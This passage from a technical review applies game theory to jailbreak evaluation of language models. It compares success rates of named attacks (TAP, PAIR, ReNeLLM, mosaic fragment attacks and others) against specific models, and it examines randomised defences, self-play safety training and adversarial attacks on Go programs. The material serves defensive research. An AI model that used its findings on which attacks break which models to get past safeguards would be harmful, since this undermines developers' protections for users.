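where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and δ is the logit of the attacker's test score minus the logit of the target's. An attacker as capable as its target would succeed about 31 percent of the time. An attacker that scores 60 percent on the test, facing a target that scores 80 percent, would succeed about 8 percent of the time. Like Elo, the formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so it leaves no room for circles.

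Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted. Capability is therefore a poor rating for these models, but they might still fit into a ranking if safety training were measured separately. A more serious limitation is that counting only each attacker's best method hides differences between methods. Panfilov and colleagues found that PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, and a related method, TAP, did better overall. But Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, and PAP, which uses persuasion, did better against the more robust targets.

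Comparisons between models are also mixed. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most resistant of four models and Pixtral Large the most vulnerable, with GPT-5 and Qwen Omni in between. The developers' previous generation of models had ranked in the same order, but these rankings use averages over languages and types of input, and the results differed between languages. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), however, adding jailbreaks to plain harmful requests changed the ranking. Attack success rates rose at least several-fold against Llama models but sometimes fell against Claude models. *Risk Under Pressure* reproduced one of its reversals on a second set of requests, where extra safety training again made Qwen3-4B easier to break with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

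### Three recent Claude models

The red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, cited earlier for its low success rates, now also covers the newer Fable 5.1. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models labelled the response harmful. TAP tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the most promising, while PAP tries to persuade the model only once.

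| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Codes and other fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP, cybersecurity requests only | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| TAP, child safety requests only | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| TAP, ethical and social requests only | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

In the first four rows, Fable 5 is the most robust model against every attack, and TAP is the most successful attack against every model. The defender would therefore deploy Fable 5 and the attackers would use TAP, which would succeed 5.0 percent of the time. TAP has the same role as A4, so the equilibrium and worst-attacker scores are the same, and all three definitions rank Fable 5 first.

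The last three rows are different. Fable 5.1 is the weakest model on ethical and social requests, such as hate speech, but the strongest on child safety. If attackers could choose any category, they would send Fable 5.1 ethical and social requests. The defender would then switch to Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, which are almost tied on those requests. The attackers would respond by switching to child safety requests, and the defender would return to Fable 5.1. Over all ten categories, the defender can hold attackers to 10.2 percent by choosing one model, and attackers can guarantee themselves 8.0 percent by choosing one category. The gap between these figures means there is a circle, though a small one. It matters only if attackers will accept any category of harmful content, and someone who wants malware is unlikely to accept hate speech instead.

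Parts of the ranking are also less certain than they look in the table. Fable 5 did not respond to 44 percent of the TAP and PAP attempts. Among the attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded 10.1 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7 percent against Fable 5 and 12.1 percent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5's large lead against TAP therefore came mostly from not responding, although its lead against PAP remained. Franco also had to use a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised the success rates against it. If one or two judges had been enough to confirm a success, Opus 4.8 would have ranked last instead of Fable 5.1. The PAIR test of Fable 5 covered only about half of the subcategories.

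### A circle in a published table

In a larger table, attack methods and models do beat each other in a circle. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The rows below show the success rates, in percent, of five of those attacks against the four models with the lowest averages. The equilibrium scores come from solving the full table as a game.

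| Attack or score | Qwen2.5-Max | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | 73.0 | 53.0 | 35.5 | 25.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 27.0 |
| GPTFuzzer | 15.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 64.0 |
| PAIR | 47.5 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 |
| CodeAttacker | 69.5 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 28.0 |
| Average score, all 13 attacks | 35.1 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Worst-attacker score | 73.0 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 64.0 |
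| Equilibrium score | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

If the defender deploys Gemini, the attackers' best choice is GPTFuzzer, which varies ready-made prompts. Claude resists GPTFuzzer best but is weak against ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task. Qwen2.5-Max blocks ReNeLLM completely but is weak against ActorBreaker, which works through a long conversation. Gemini resists ActorBreaker best, which completes the circle. Each choice is the best response available among the ten models and 13 attacks. The defender can guarantee only 64 percent with a single model, and the attackers can guarantee only 28 percent with a single attack, CodeAttacker.

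The ranking in this table depends on the definition of robustness. O1-mini has the best average score, Gemini has the best score against its worst attacker, and all four models tie at equilibrium. Claude is second on average but last against its worst attacker.

The results also have a strong transitive part. O1-mini resisted each of the 13 attacks better than five of the six models not shown. Each model's average vulnerability and each attack's average strength together account for about 63 percent of the variation in the full table, compared with 2 percent in the running example. But the circle runs through the more robust models, whereas in a spinning top the circles should shrink as skill increases. One possible reason is that each developer had trained its models against different attacks, but the table is not enough to confirm this.

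Sampling error probably doesn't explain the circle, because each switch in it changes the success rate by at least 39 percentage points. ReNeLLM's zero success rate against Qwen2.5-Max is suspicious, since the attack succeeded at least 66 percent of the time against every other model except Gemini. A filter on the company's service could have caused the zero. But even without Qwen2.5-Max, there is a shorter circle in which the defender moves from Claude to Gemini to escape ReNeLLM, then back to Claude to escape GPTFuzzer.

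How testers count successes could also create or hide reversals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. In the same study, translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to a keyword-based judge, but 2.7 percent according to a language model judge.

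At equilibrium in the table from Xu and colleagues, the attackers use PAIR for about 45 percent of attempts, ReNeLLM for 30, ActorBreaker for 16 and CodeAttacker for 9. They never use GPTFuzzer, even though it is part of the circle. In a separate stability test, results for ReNeLLM and PAIR varied the most from one prompt to the next. Because these two attacks make up three-quarters of the equilibrium mixture, a tester should rerun them before relying on the scores.

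## Does the attacker know which model it faces?

In the table from Xu and colleagues, no single model keeps every attack's success rate below 64 percent, but the value of the game is 39.3 percent. A defender achieves this lower rate by choosing a model at random for each attempt, with probabilities of 46 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 26 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 19 percent for Qwen2.5-Max and 9 percent for o1-mini. The rate holds even if attackers know these probabilities, as long as they can't tell which model they face. If they could tell, they would use the best attack against each model and succeed about 70 percent of the time, which is worse for the defender than deploying Gemini alone.

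The equilibrium value is therefore a guarantee only for a defender who really uses the mixture and keeps each draw secret. In the running example, the attack success rate ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on what each side can see:

| What the two sides know | Defender's choice | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The defender recognises the attack before choosing a model | M3 for A1, M1 for A2, M2 for A3 | 0.1 |
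| Attackers know the shares but not the draw | M1, M2 or M3, a third each | 0.4 |
| Attackers know which single model the defender uses | M4 | 0.5 |
| Attackers see each draw | M1, M2 or M3, a third each | 0.9 |

The value of 0.4 comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If the defender uses the shares p(m) and the attackers use q(a), then

min_p max_q Σₘ Σₐ p(m) q(a) L(m, a) = max_q min_p Σₘ Σₐ p(m) q(a) L(m, a)

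The defender chooses shares first on the left side of the equation, and the attackers choose first on the right. Both sides equal the value of the game, so the order makes no difference, and attackers gain nothing by learning the shares. The order does matter if the defender and the attackers must each settle on a single choice, because the two sides of the equation then become the 0.5 and 0.1 from the earlier test for a circle.

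An attacker can know which model it faces in many deployments, because no random draw selects the model. A developer who builds on a model through its programming interface usually selects it by name, and an attacker can do the same and test one method after another. When attackers can study a fixed model this way, the score that applies is its worst-attacker score, which is 0.9 for M1.

The mixture can be less robust than M4 even if attackers only sometimes recognise which model they face. Suppose they recognise it in a share d of attempts, perhaps from its writing style, and learn nothing in the rest. Their success rate against the mixture is then 0.4(1 − d) + 0.9d, which exceeds M4's 0.5 once d passes 20 percent.

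### Retries give the draw away

An attacker that can retry may learn from its failures which model it faces. Suppose the defender draws M1, M2 or M3 at the start of each session, and the attacker tries A1, A2 and A3 in turn on the same request. If attempts succeed or fail independently, this sequence breaks M1 on 92.8 percent of requests, as in the earlier calculation. M2 and M3 have the same three success rates in a different order, so the mixture's rate is also 92.8 percent.

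If the defender makes a new draw for every attempt, each one succeeds 40 percent of the time and the total is 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4 percent. The table compares both policies with M4, assuming that the attacker spreads its attempts over the methods as well as possible:

| Attempts | One draw per session | New draw for each attempt | M4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 64.0% | 75.0% |
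| 3 | 92.8% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 95.3% | 98.4% |

If the model is drawn once per session, the mixture is more robust than M4 against one or two attempts and less robust against three or more. If A1 fails, the probability that the model is M1 drops from 33 to about 6 percent, because A1 would usually have broken it. A2 and A3 then each have a 51 percent chance of success. If A1 and A2 both fail, the model is M3 with probability 81 percent, and A3 has a 76 percent chance of success. Drawing a new model for every attempt makes these failures uninformative, but users would have to accept changes in style and ability mid-conversation.

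The advantage of redrawing also depends on repeated attempts being independent. Suppose instead that a method either always or never breaks a given request on a given model. An attacker who keeps repeating A1 against M4 still succeeds on only half of the requests. If the model is redrawn from a mixture for each attempt, the same attacker will eventually face M1 and so succeed on at least 90 percent of requests. Redrawing then lets a persistent attacker reach whichever model is weakest on each request.

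Attackers can also learn from the content of a failed response, as they did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that an attacker model broke more test cases with sequential queries than with the same number of separate tries, especially with many queries. The table above leaves out this kind of learning.

### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. The airport guard and robber described earlier are one example, and a developer who releases a model for attackers to study is another. If the developer can commit to a mixture, its best choice is the solution to the defender's linear program given earlier. In a zero-sum game, this is therefore a Nash equilibrium mixture, and it guarantees the developer the value of the game.

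*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes Stackelberg security games as a basis for AI safety. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols. In AI, the limited resource to be allocated could be staff who check training data for sabotage, reviewers who test a model before release, or the models a company assigns to different tasks.

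An invented example shows why the defender should randomise. Each week, one review team can examine either a model's medical uses or its coding uses. A missed flaw does 10 units of damage in medicine and 5 in coding. If the team always reviews medicine, an attacker can do 5 units of damage in coding. If the team chooses at random each week, with a two-thirds chance of reviewing medicine, the expected damage is 10 × 1/3 = 3.3 in medicine and 5 × 2/3 = 3.3 in coding.

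Kim and colleagues concede that attackers will rarely know the whole policy. They defend assuming that attackers do know it as a cautious choice, since attackers often learn parts of a policy, such as which data the staff tend to recheck. A policy that holds up against attackers who know it should also hold up against those who know less. But this caution can let more attacks succeed when attackers don't react to the model. Under the earlier 70-20-10 mix of such attackers, the equilibrium mixture allows a 40 percent success rate, compared with 20 percent for M3 alone.

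The proposal includes no experiments, and Kim and colleagues list several obstacles. A developer would have to estimate the damage from each kind of failure, often while the system is already in use. The range of tasks is also open-ended, unlike the list of gates at an airport.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the idea within a conversation. The model commits to a response, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. In the paper's example, a model declines to play a bomb-themed character but offers a safety tip. The tip gives the attacker an opening for a follow-up question, whereas refusing outright would have ended the attempt.

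Han and Zhu call the exact solution intractable because the number of possible prompts is unbounded. Their defence searches for dangerous prompts near the current one and blocks them. It treats an area as stable if sampled nearby prompts have a low average success rate, which is a weak test against a persistent attacker. If 1 percent of nearby prompts work, someone who tries 100 of them at random has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works.

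### Randomised image classifiers

Image-recognition researchers have tested hidden draws directly. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who makes small changes to pictures and incurs at least a small penalty for each change. It proves that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The best attack on any fixed classifier differs from the attack that the classifier was trained to resist. An attack designed without knowing the classifier is also weaker than one tailored to it.

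Pinot and colleagues then built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first to resist attacks and the second on pictures that fooled the first. For each picture, the defender chose a network at random, with an 80 percent chance of using the first and a 20 percent chance of using the second. The attacker knew both networks and these probabilities, but not which network would be chosen. On CIFAR-10, the mixture labelled 55 percent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42 percent for a single network trained to resist attacks. On unaltered pictures, the mixture was slightly less accurate than the single network, at 80 percent compared with 83.

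Pinot and colleagues warned that their method had no certified level of accuracy and that better attacks might exist. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that the usual attack can miss changes that fool a mixture, and designed a better one that finds them. Against the new attack, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single network trained to resist attacks, which showed that their earlier advantage had come from the weakness of the attack rather than from hiding which network was drawn.

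The theory does not depend on that experiment. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half of the points are blue and lie at 0. The other half are red, split evenly between −1 and +1. An attacker can move any point by up to 1. One of two classifiers labels a point red only if it is left of −½, and the other only if it is right of +½.

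The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point by moving red points to 0 and blue points to the side that the classifier labels red. If the defender picks between the two classifiers by coin toss, the attacker has to guess which side to use for the blue points. Half of the attacks on blue points then fail, and the error rate drops from 1 to ¾. The coin toss improves on both classifiers, but a classifier that labels every point blue would do better still, with an error rate of ½.

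Meunier and colleagues also prove a version of the minimax theorem for classifiers with infinitely many possible settings. If both sides can randomise, the defender can get as close as it likes to the error rate it would face if the attacker had to move first. The defender still has to find a good mixture of classifiers by training and testing networks, because the theorem does not provide one.

### Two safety theorems

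A defender that could respond safely to every prompt would not need to choose a model at random and hide the choice from the attacker. Two recent methods train language models towards this goal by having an attacker and a defender play against each other, and each comes with a theorem about the game's equilibrium.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. In the idealised game, a judge gives the defender −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and a refusal scores 0. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. According to the paper's theorem, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium.

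The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could send only that prompt and give the defender a score of −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score would be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

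This argument treats the response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem then guarantees only an average score of at least 0. A defender can meet that guarantee by giving an excellent response worth 1 half the time and an unsafe one worth −1 the other half.

The problem can arise only for prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because the defender would gain by dropping an unsafe response to any prompt the attacker does send. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require the defender to choose the best response to unused prompts, but a real attacker could still send them.

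MAGIC trains two separate models and treats the game as sequential, with the defender responding after it sees the prompt. Its theorem uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to every prompt, including those the attacker would never choose. For any prompt, some refusal or other safe response scores at least 0, so the highest available score is at least 0. If the defender ever gave a lower-scoring response, it could raise its average by replacing it. Every response it might give therefore has the highest score and is safe.

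This proof makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy. It assumes only that the defender gives the best-scoring response to every prompt, though that is a very strong condition. The order of moves also fits Stackelberg games, in which the defender moves first, because a developer fixes the model before attackers study it. The fixed model still receives each prompt before responding. Attackers can search for any prompt that the training missed, so the guarantee should cover every prompt.

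Both theorems assume that a safe response always exists. Refusing is usually safe, although it could be dangerous if someone asks for help after an overdose. The assumption also makes it easy for a defender to be safe but useless. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a defender who refuses everything is at equilibrium if only safety counts.

Judging one response at a time can also miss attacks spread across several prompts. La Malfa and colleagues study mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into fragments that are harmless on their own. The same fragment can appear in one innocent conversation and complete an attack in another. They prove that a defender who sees only a fixed number of recent prompts cannot, in general, prevent every such attack and still help the innocent user. In their experiments, training the attacker raised the success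 rate against the original Qwen3.6-35B from 17 to 29 percent, and training the defender lowered it from 17 to 7.7 percent.

The guarantees also depend on the judge. If the judge labels a harmful response as safe, an equilibrium defender may give that response. Different judges can give considerably different results for the same model. On one set of jailbreaks, Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 17.9 percent against the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B, with WildGuard as the judge. Wen and colleagues measured 25.5 percent with Qwen3Guard, though other differences in their set-up may have contributed.

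Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues say so, and Jaques's talk on Self-RedTeam, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), includes the same condition. Wen and colleagues consider an exact solution generally intractable and instead train each side in turn while the other stays fixed. In the running example, if each side in turn plays its best response, their choices repeat in a cycle. The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* finds that attackers can combine devices such as role-play, metaphor and fiction in more ways than a defender can realistically monitor.

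### How safe the trained models are

Self-RedTeam made models substantially safer, but it left them far from the theorem's endpoint. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, the success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.2 to 37.2 percent. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent, and that of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, fell from 76 to 66 percent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report reductions of up to 95 percent. One such drop, from only 6.3 percent to 0.3, was for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests without a jailbreak.

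Wen and colleagues compared both methods with two defences that require no training. Self-Eval asks the model to check its own response and blocks it if it seems harmful. SmoothLLM is a randomised defence that changes a few characters in each of ten copies of the prompt and follows the majority result. The table gives the success rates of five attacks against Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge:

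| Attack | No defence | Self-Eval | SmoothLLM | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 28.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 37.2% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 50.0% | 61.3% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 42.8% | 62.2% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 89.1% | 70.3% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Average | 55.0% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 38.3% | 30.3% |

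SmoothLLM more than halved the success rate of GCG, whose strings of characters are easy to disrupt. It made little difference to TAP, and AutoDAN did better against it than against the undefended model. Random spelling changes do little to stop attacks that rely on the meaning of a prompt. Self-Eval scored better than no defence on average but worse against its strongest attacker. A filter that only blocks responses shouldn't make a fixed attack more successful, so AutoDAN-Turbo's 89.1 percent probably reflects differences between runs.

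MAGIC did best against all five attacks, and AutoDAN-Turbo was the strongest attack against every version of the model. The defender would therefore gain nothing by mixing these defences, and the best single defence and the best mixture both let 54.7 percent of attacks succeed. At that rate, MAGIC's defender is far from the theorem's equilibrium, where the defender never gives an unsafe response if the judge is right.

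Evidence is mixed on whether training against an adapting attacker makes models safer than training against a fixed one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that self-play reduced the WildJailbreak rate for Qwen2.5-14B to 37.2 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for similar training on fixed attacks. In Wen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, training against a frozen attacker gave a rate of 12.7 percent, lower than the 19.8 percent for full MAGIC, but the resulting defender answered only 81 percent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 94.5 percent for MAGIC's.

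Wen and colleagues' multi-turn test provides a rough check on the retry calculation. X-Teaming tried ten strategies for each harmful request. Against MAGIC's defender, 43 percent of the attempts succeeded, and at least one strategy worked on 85.4 percent of requests. Ten independent attempts, each with a 43 percent chance of success, would have broken 99.6 percent of requests. Some requests were evidently much harder to break than others, so extrapolating from the single-attempt success rate would have overstated the effect of retries. Testers who want to know how a model holds up after ten tries should measure that directly.

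## What if the most dangerous attacker is missing from the table?

Suppose a tester can run all four models in the running example but has found only A1 and A2. M3 then looks safest, or tied for safest, by every definition. Its average score is 0.15, its worst-attacker score is 0.2, and its equilibrium score is 0.189, the same as M1's. If A3 also exists, a developer who deploys M3 on this evidence is exposed to an attacker that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

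Mixing models can still leave the defender vulnerable to an attacker missing from the table. If the defender uses M3 with probability p and M1 otherwise, A1 succeeds at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8p and A2 at a rate of 0.1 + 0.1p. Both rates equal 0.189, the equilibrium value, at p = 8/9. Against this mixture, A3 succeeds at a rate of 8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 0.2 = 0.822. The equilibrium guarantee covers only A1, A2 and mixtures of them.

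If the set of models is fixed, a missing attacker can make the value of the game look too low, but never too high. Attackers can always ignore a new method, so adding one never reduces what they can guarantee themselves. The scores of individual models can rise or fall. When the tester adds A3, M3's equilibrium score rises from 0.189 to 0.4, but M2's falls from 0.822 to 0.4, because the attackers no longer use A2 for eight-ninths of their attempts.

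An incomplete table can also lead a developer to discard a useful model. M2 is the best response to A3, but it seems useless when A3 is missing from the table, because M3 resists both A1 and A2 better. If the developer has deleted M2 by the time A3 appears, the lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee is 0.5 instead of 0.4. M2 belongs to a circle that the tester has only partly observed, a problem Balduzzi and colleagues warn about.

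### Growing the table

The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, searches for missing strategies systematically. An oracle here is a search that returns the best response to a given mixture. The tester starts with a small table, finds its equilibrium, and asks for the best attacker against the defender's mixture and the best model against the attackers' mixture. If either is new, the tester adds it and solves the larger table. Starting from M1 and A1, the method takes five rounds:

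| Round | Models | Attackers | Value of this table | Best attacker against the defender's mixture | Best model against the attackers' mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | A1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | M1, M3 | A1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 3 | M1, M3 | A1, A3 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.147 |
| 4 | M1, M2, M3 | A1, A3 | 0.189 | 0.822 | 0.189 |
| 5 | M1, M2, M3 | A1, A2, A3 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

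The last two columns give the success rates when the oracles can choose from the full set of attackers and models. The true value always lies between them, and the method stops when they meet. A tester who stopped after round 4 would report less than half the true value. The method never adds M4, because M4 is never the best response.

With only three attackers, the oracle can try them all. In a large game it has to be a training process. Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalised the method in 2017 as policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeats four steps:

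1. Run every attacker in the table against every model and record the success rates.
2. Choose a mixture of models and a mixture of attackers from the table.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of models, and a new model against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the table and return to step 1.

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) explains that several older training methods are special cases of PSRO, each with a different rule in step 2. Picking only the newest opponent gives self-play, mixing all opponents so far uniformly gives fictitious play (a method from the 1950s), and using the Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues worried that a response to the equilibrium might overfit to it, so one of their rules gives every known strategy at least a small probability.

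Balduzzi and colleagues added another rule, the rectified Nash response, for games in which all players choose from the same strategies. It trains each player in the equilibrium mixture only against the opponents that player already beats or ties, so that the player builds on its strengths. They reasoned that training rock against paper would make it more like scissors. The rule can go wrong by producing many narrow specialists if every player has some trick that works on only one opponent.

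Balduzzi and colleagues compared the rules in Blotto, where each player divides ten coins among three areas, and gave each rule the same number of training steps. The rectified Nash response produced the strongest population at every training budget they tried. The uniform and Nash responses did about equally well, and self-play did worst. But that comparison counted only self-play's final player. When they included all the players self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed the uniform and Nash responses. Keeping old opponents therefore mattered more in Blotto than weighting them by an equilibrium.

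In every round, PSRO searches for the best attacker against some mixture of models. The worst-attacker score requires the same search, except that its target is not a mixture and doesn't change. An evaluator who prefers the equilibrium score therefore still faces the hard part of the worst-case definition, which is finding the best attacker. If the search in round 4 misses A2, PSRO stops and reports 0.189 as final.

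### Noise in the cells

An equilibrium can be wrong because the success rates in the table are inaccurate or because strategies are missing. More attempts reduce only the first error, and statisticians can say how many are needed. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to stray from the truth. For a table of K success rates, each based on n attempts, all K are within

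ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

To estimate all 12 cells of the running example to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs 1,235 attempts per cell, or 14,820 in total. With 100 attempts per cell, the margin is 0.18. The number of attempts needed per cell grows only logarithmically with the number of cells. A table with 1,000 attackers and four models needs 2,397 attempts per cell, less than twice as many, although the total rises to about 9.6 million.

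Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, had derived a similar bound by assuming that errors in different cells are independent. In the running example, that assumption reduces the number of attempts needed by only four per cell. It is also doubtful in red-teaming, where testers usually run every attacker on the same harmful requests. If the sample contains many easy requests, all the success rates rise together. The bound from Areyan Viqueria and colleagues still holds, as long as the tester draws the requests independently of one another.

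Both papers then work out how errors in the cells affect the equilibrium. Tuyls and colleagues prove the same 2ε limit on the gain from switching that *Re-evaluating Evaluation* does. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also prove that every true equilibrium appears in the measured table as a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain more than 2ε by switching. A tester who lists all such pairs will therefore miss no true equilibrium, and in the true game neither side can gain more than 4ε by switching from any pair on the list.

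These guarantees can be weak in practice. Tuyls and colleagues applied theirs to three versions of AlphaGo, each pair of which had played 63 to 133 times. With ε = 0.15, they could be only 78 percent confident that the best version was an approximate equilibrium, and even then a rival might have gained up to 30 percentage points. In a table of poker strategies with payoffs from −13 to 13, they had 100 samples per cell but would have needed 886,000 for 95 percent confidence at ε = 0.05. Success rates need far fewer samples because they range only from 0 to 1.

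A tester can save attempts by sampling in stages. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues' algorithm first samples everything a few times, then stops measuring any strategy that is clearly worse than another whatever the opponent does. In their experiments, it often reached the same accuracy with far less data. But a safety tester should keep the discarded attacks, because an attack that is worse against today's models may be the best one against a model added to the table later, as M2 becomes useful when A3 appears.

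### Strategies outside the table

No number of attempts at A1 and A2 would reveal A3. To measure this second error, Wang, Ma and Wellman use regret in the full game, which is the total that both sides could gain by switching to any strategy, inside or outside the table. In the double oracle example, the regret of each round's equilibrium is the gap between the last two columns. It doesn't shrink steadily:

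| Round | Regret of the table's equilibrium | Lowest regret of any mixtures in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding M2 in round 4 raises the equilibrium's regret, even though M2 is a valuable model. The equilibrium uses M2 in eight-ninths of deployments because A2, the attacker that breaks it, is still missing from the table. An even mixture of the same three models would have held every attacker to 0.4. Wang, Ma and Wellman therefore recommend judging a table by the lowest regret that mixtures of its strategies can achieve. This minimum never rises when a strategy is added, and it reaches zero exactly when the table contains a true equilibrium.

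Calculating it requires knowledge of the full game, which a tester of language models doesn't have. Wang, Ma and Wellman offer a more practical rule for comparing two search methods, which is to choose the final mixtures in the same way for both. Several earlier studies had broken this rule by judging each method with its own formula. In one of Wang, Ma and Wellman's examples, fictitious play seemed to improve in a round when it had found nothing new, because the formula had only shifted weight between old strategies. Two red teams with different search methods should likewise submit all their attacks, so that an evaluator can solve both tables in the same way.

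Another common shortcut is to pool the strategies from every search and measure regret against the pool. This gives only a lower bound on true regret, since the pool may lack the best response. Measuring this way can also reverse a ranking. In a poker game small enough to calculate exact answers, Wang, Ma and Wellman found that fictitious play had higher true regret than the other methods but lower regret against the pool. A shared library of jailbreaks carries the same risk, because a model may look strong when nobody in the group has searched properly for its weaknesses.

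### How simple attackers beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of a missing attacker comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, so it had faced a huge number of strong opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat it. These attackers could make only legal moves, but during training they could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

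Training the first attacker took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing moves directly from its network. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. They then trained again and got a completely different attack, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it undefended when the whole ring was about to be captured.

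This "cyclic" attack, named after the shape of the stones, also worked when KataGo searched ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move. The attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Against the unpatched version, it won 72 percent at ten million visits. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

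Yet both attackers lose to amateurs. Each attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model suggests that cycles become rare among the strongest players of a game such as Go, but this one includes a superhuman program and two weak players. A rating list would never have identified either attacker as a threat, because both lose to almost everyone else.

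KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the resulting networks and two other defences. One replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The other was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender.

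The final defender beat all the attackers from the first eight rounds, and given enough search, it lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had trained on. If those attackers had been the columns of a payoff table, the defender's average, worst-attacker and equilibrium scores would all have been close to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which started from an early version of the original one and had never played the intermediate defenders. This new attacker won 81 percent of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender.

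| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | New non-cyclic attacker | 512 | 91% |
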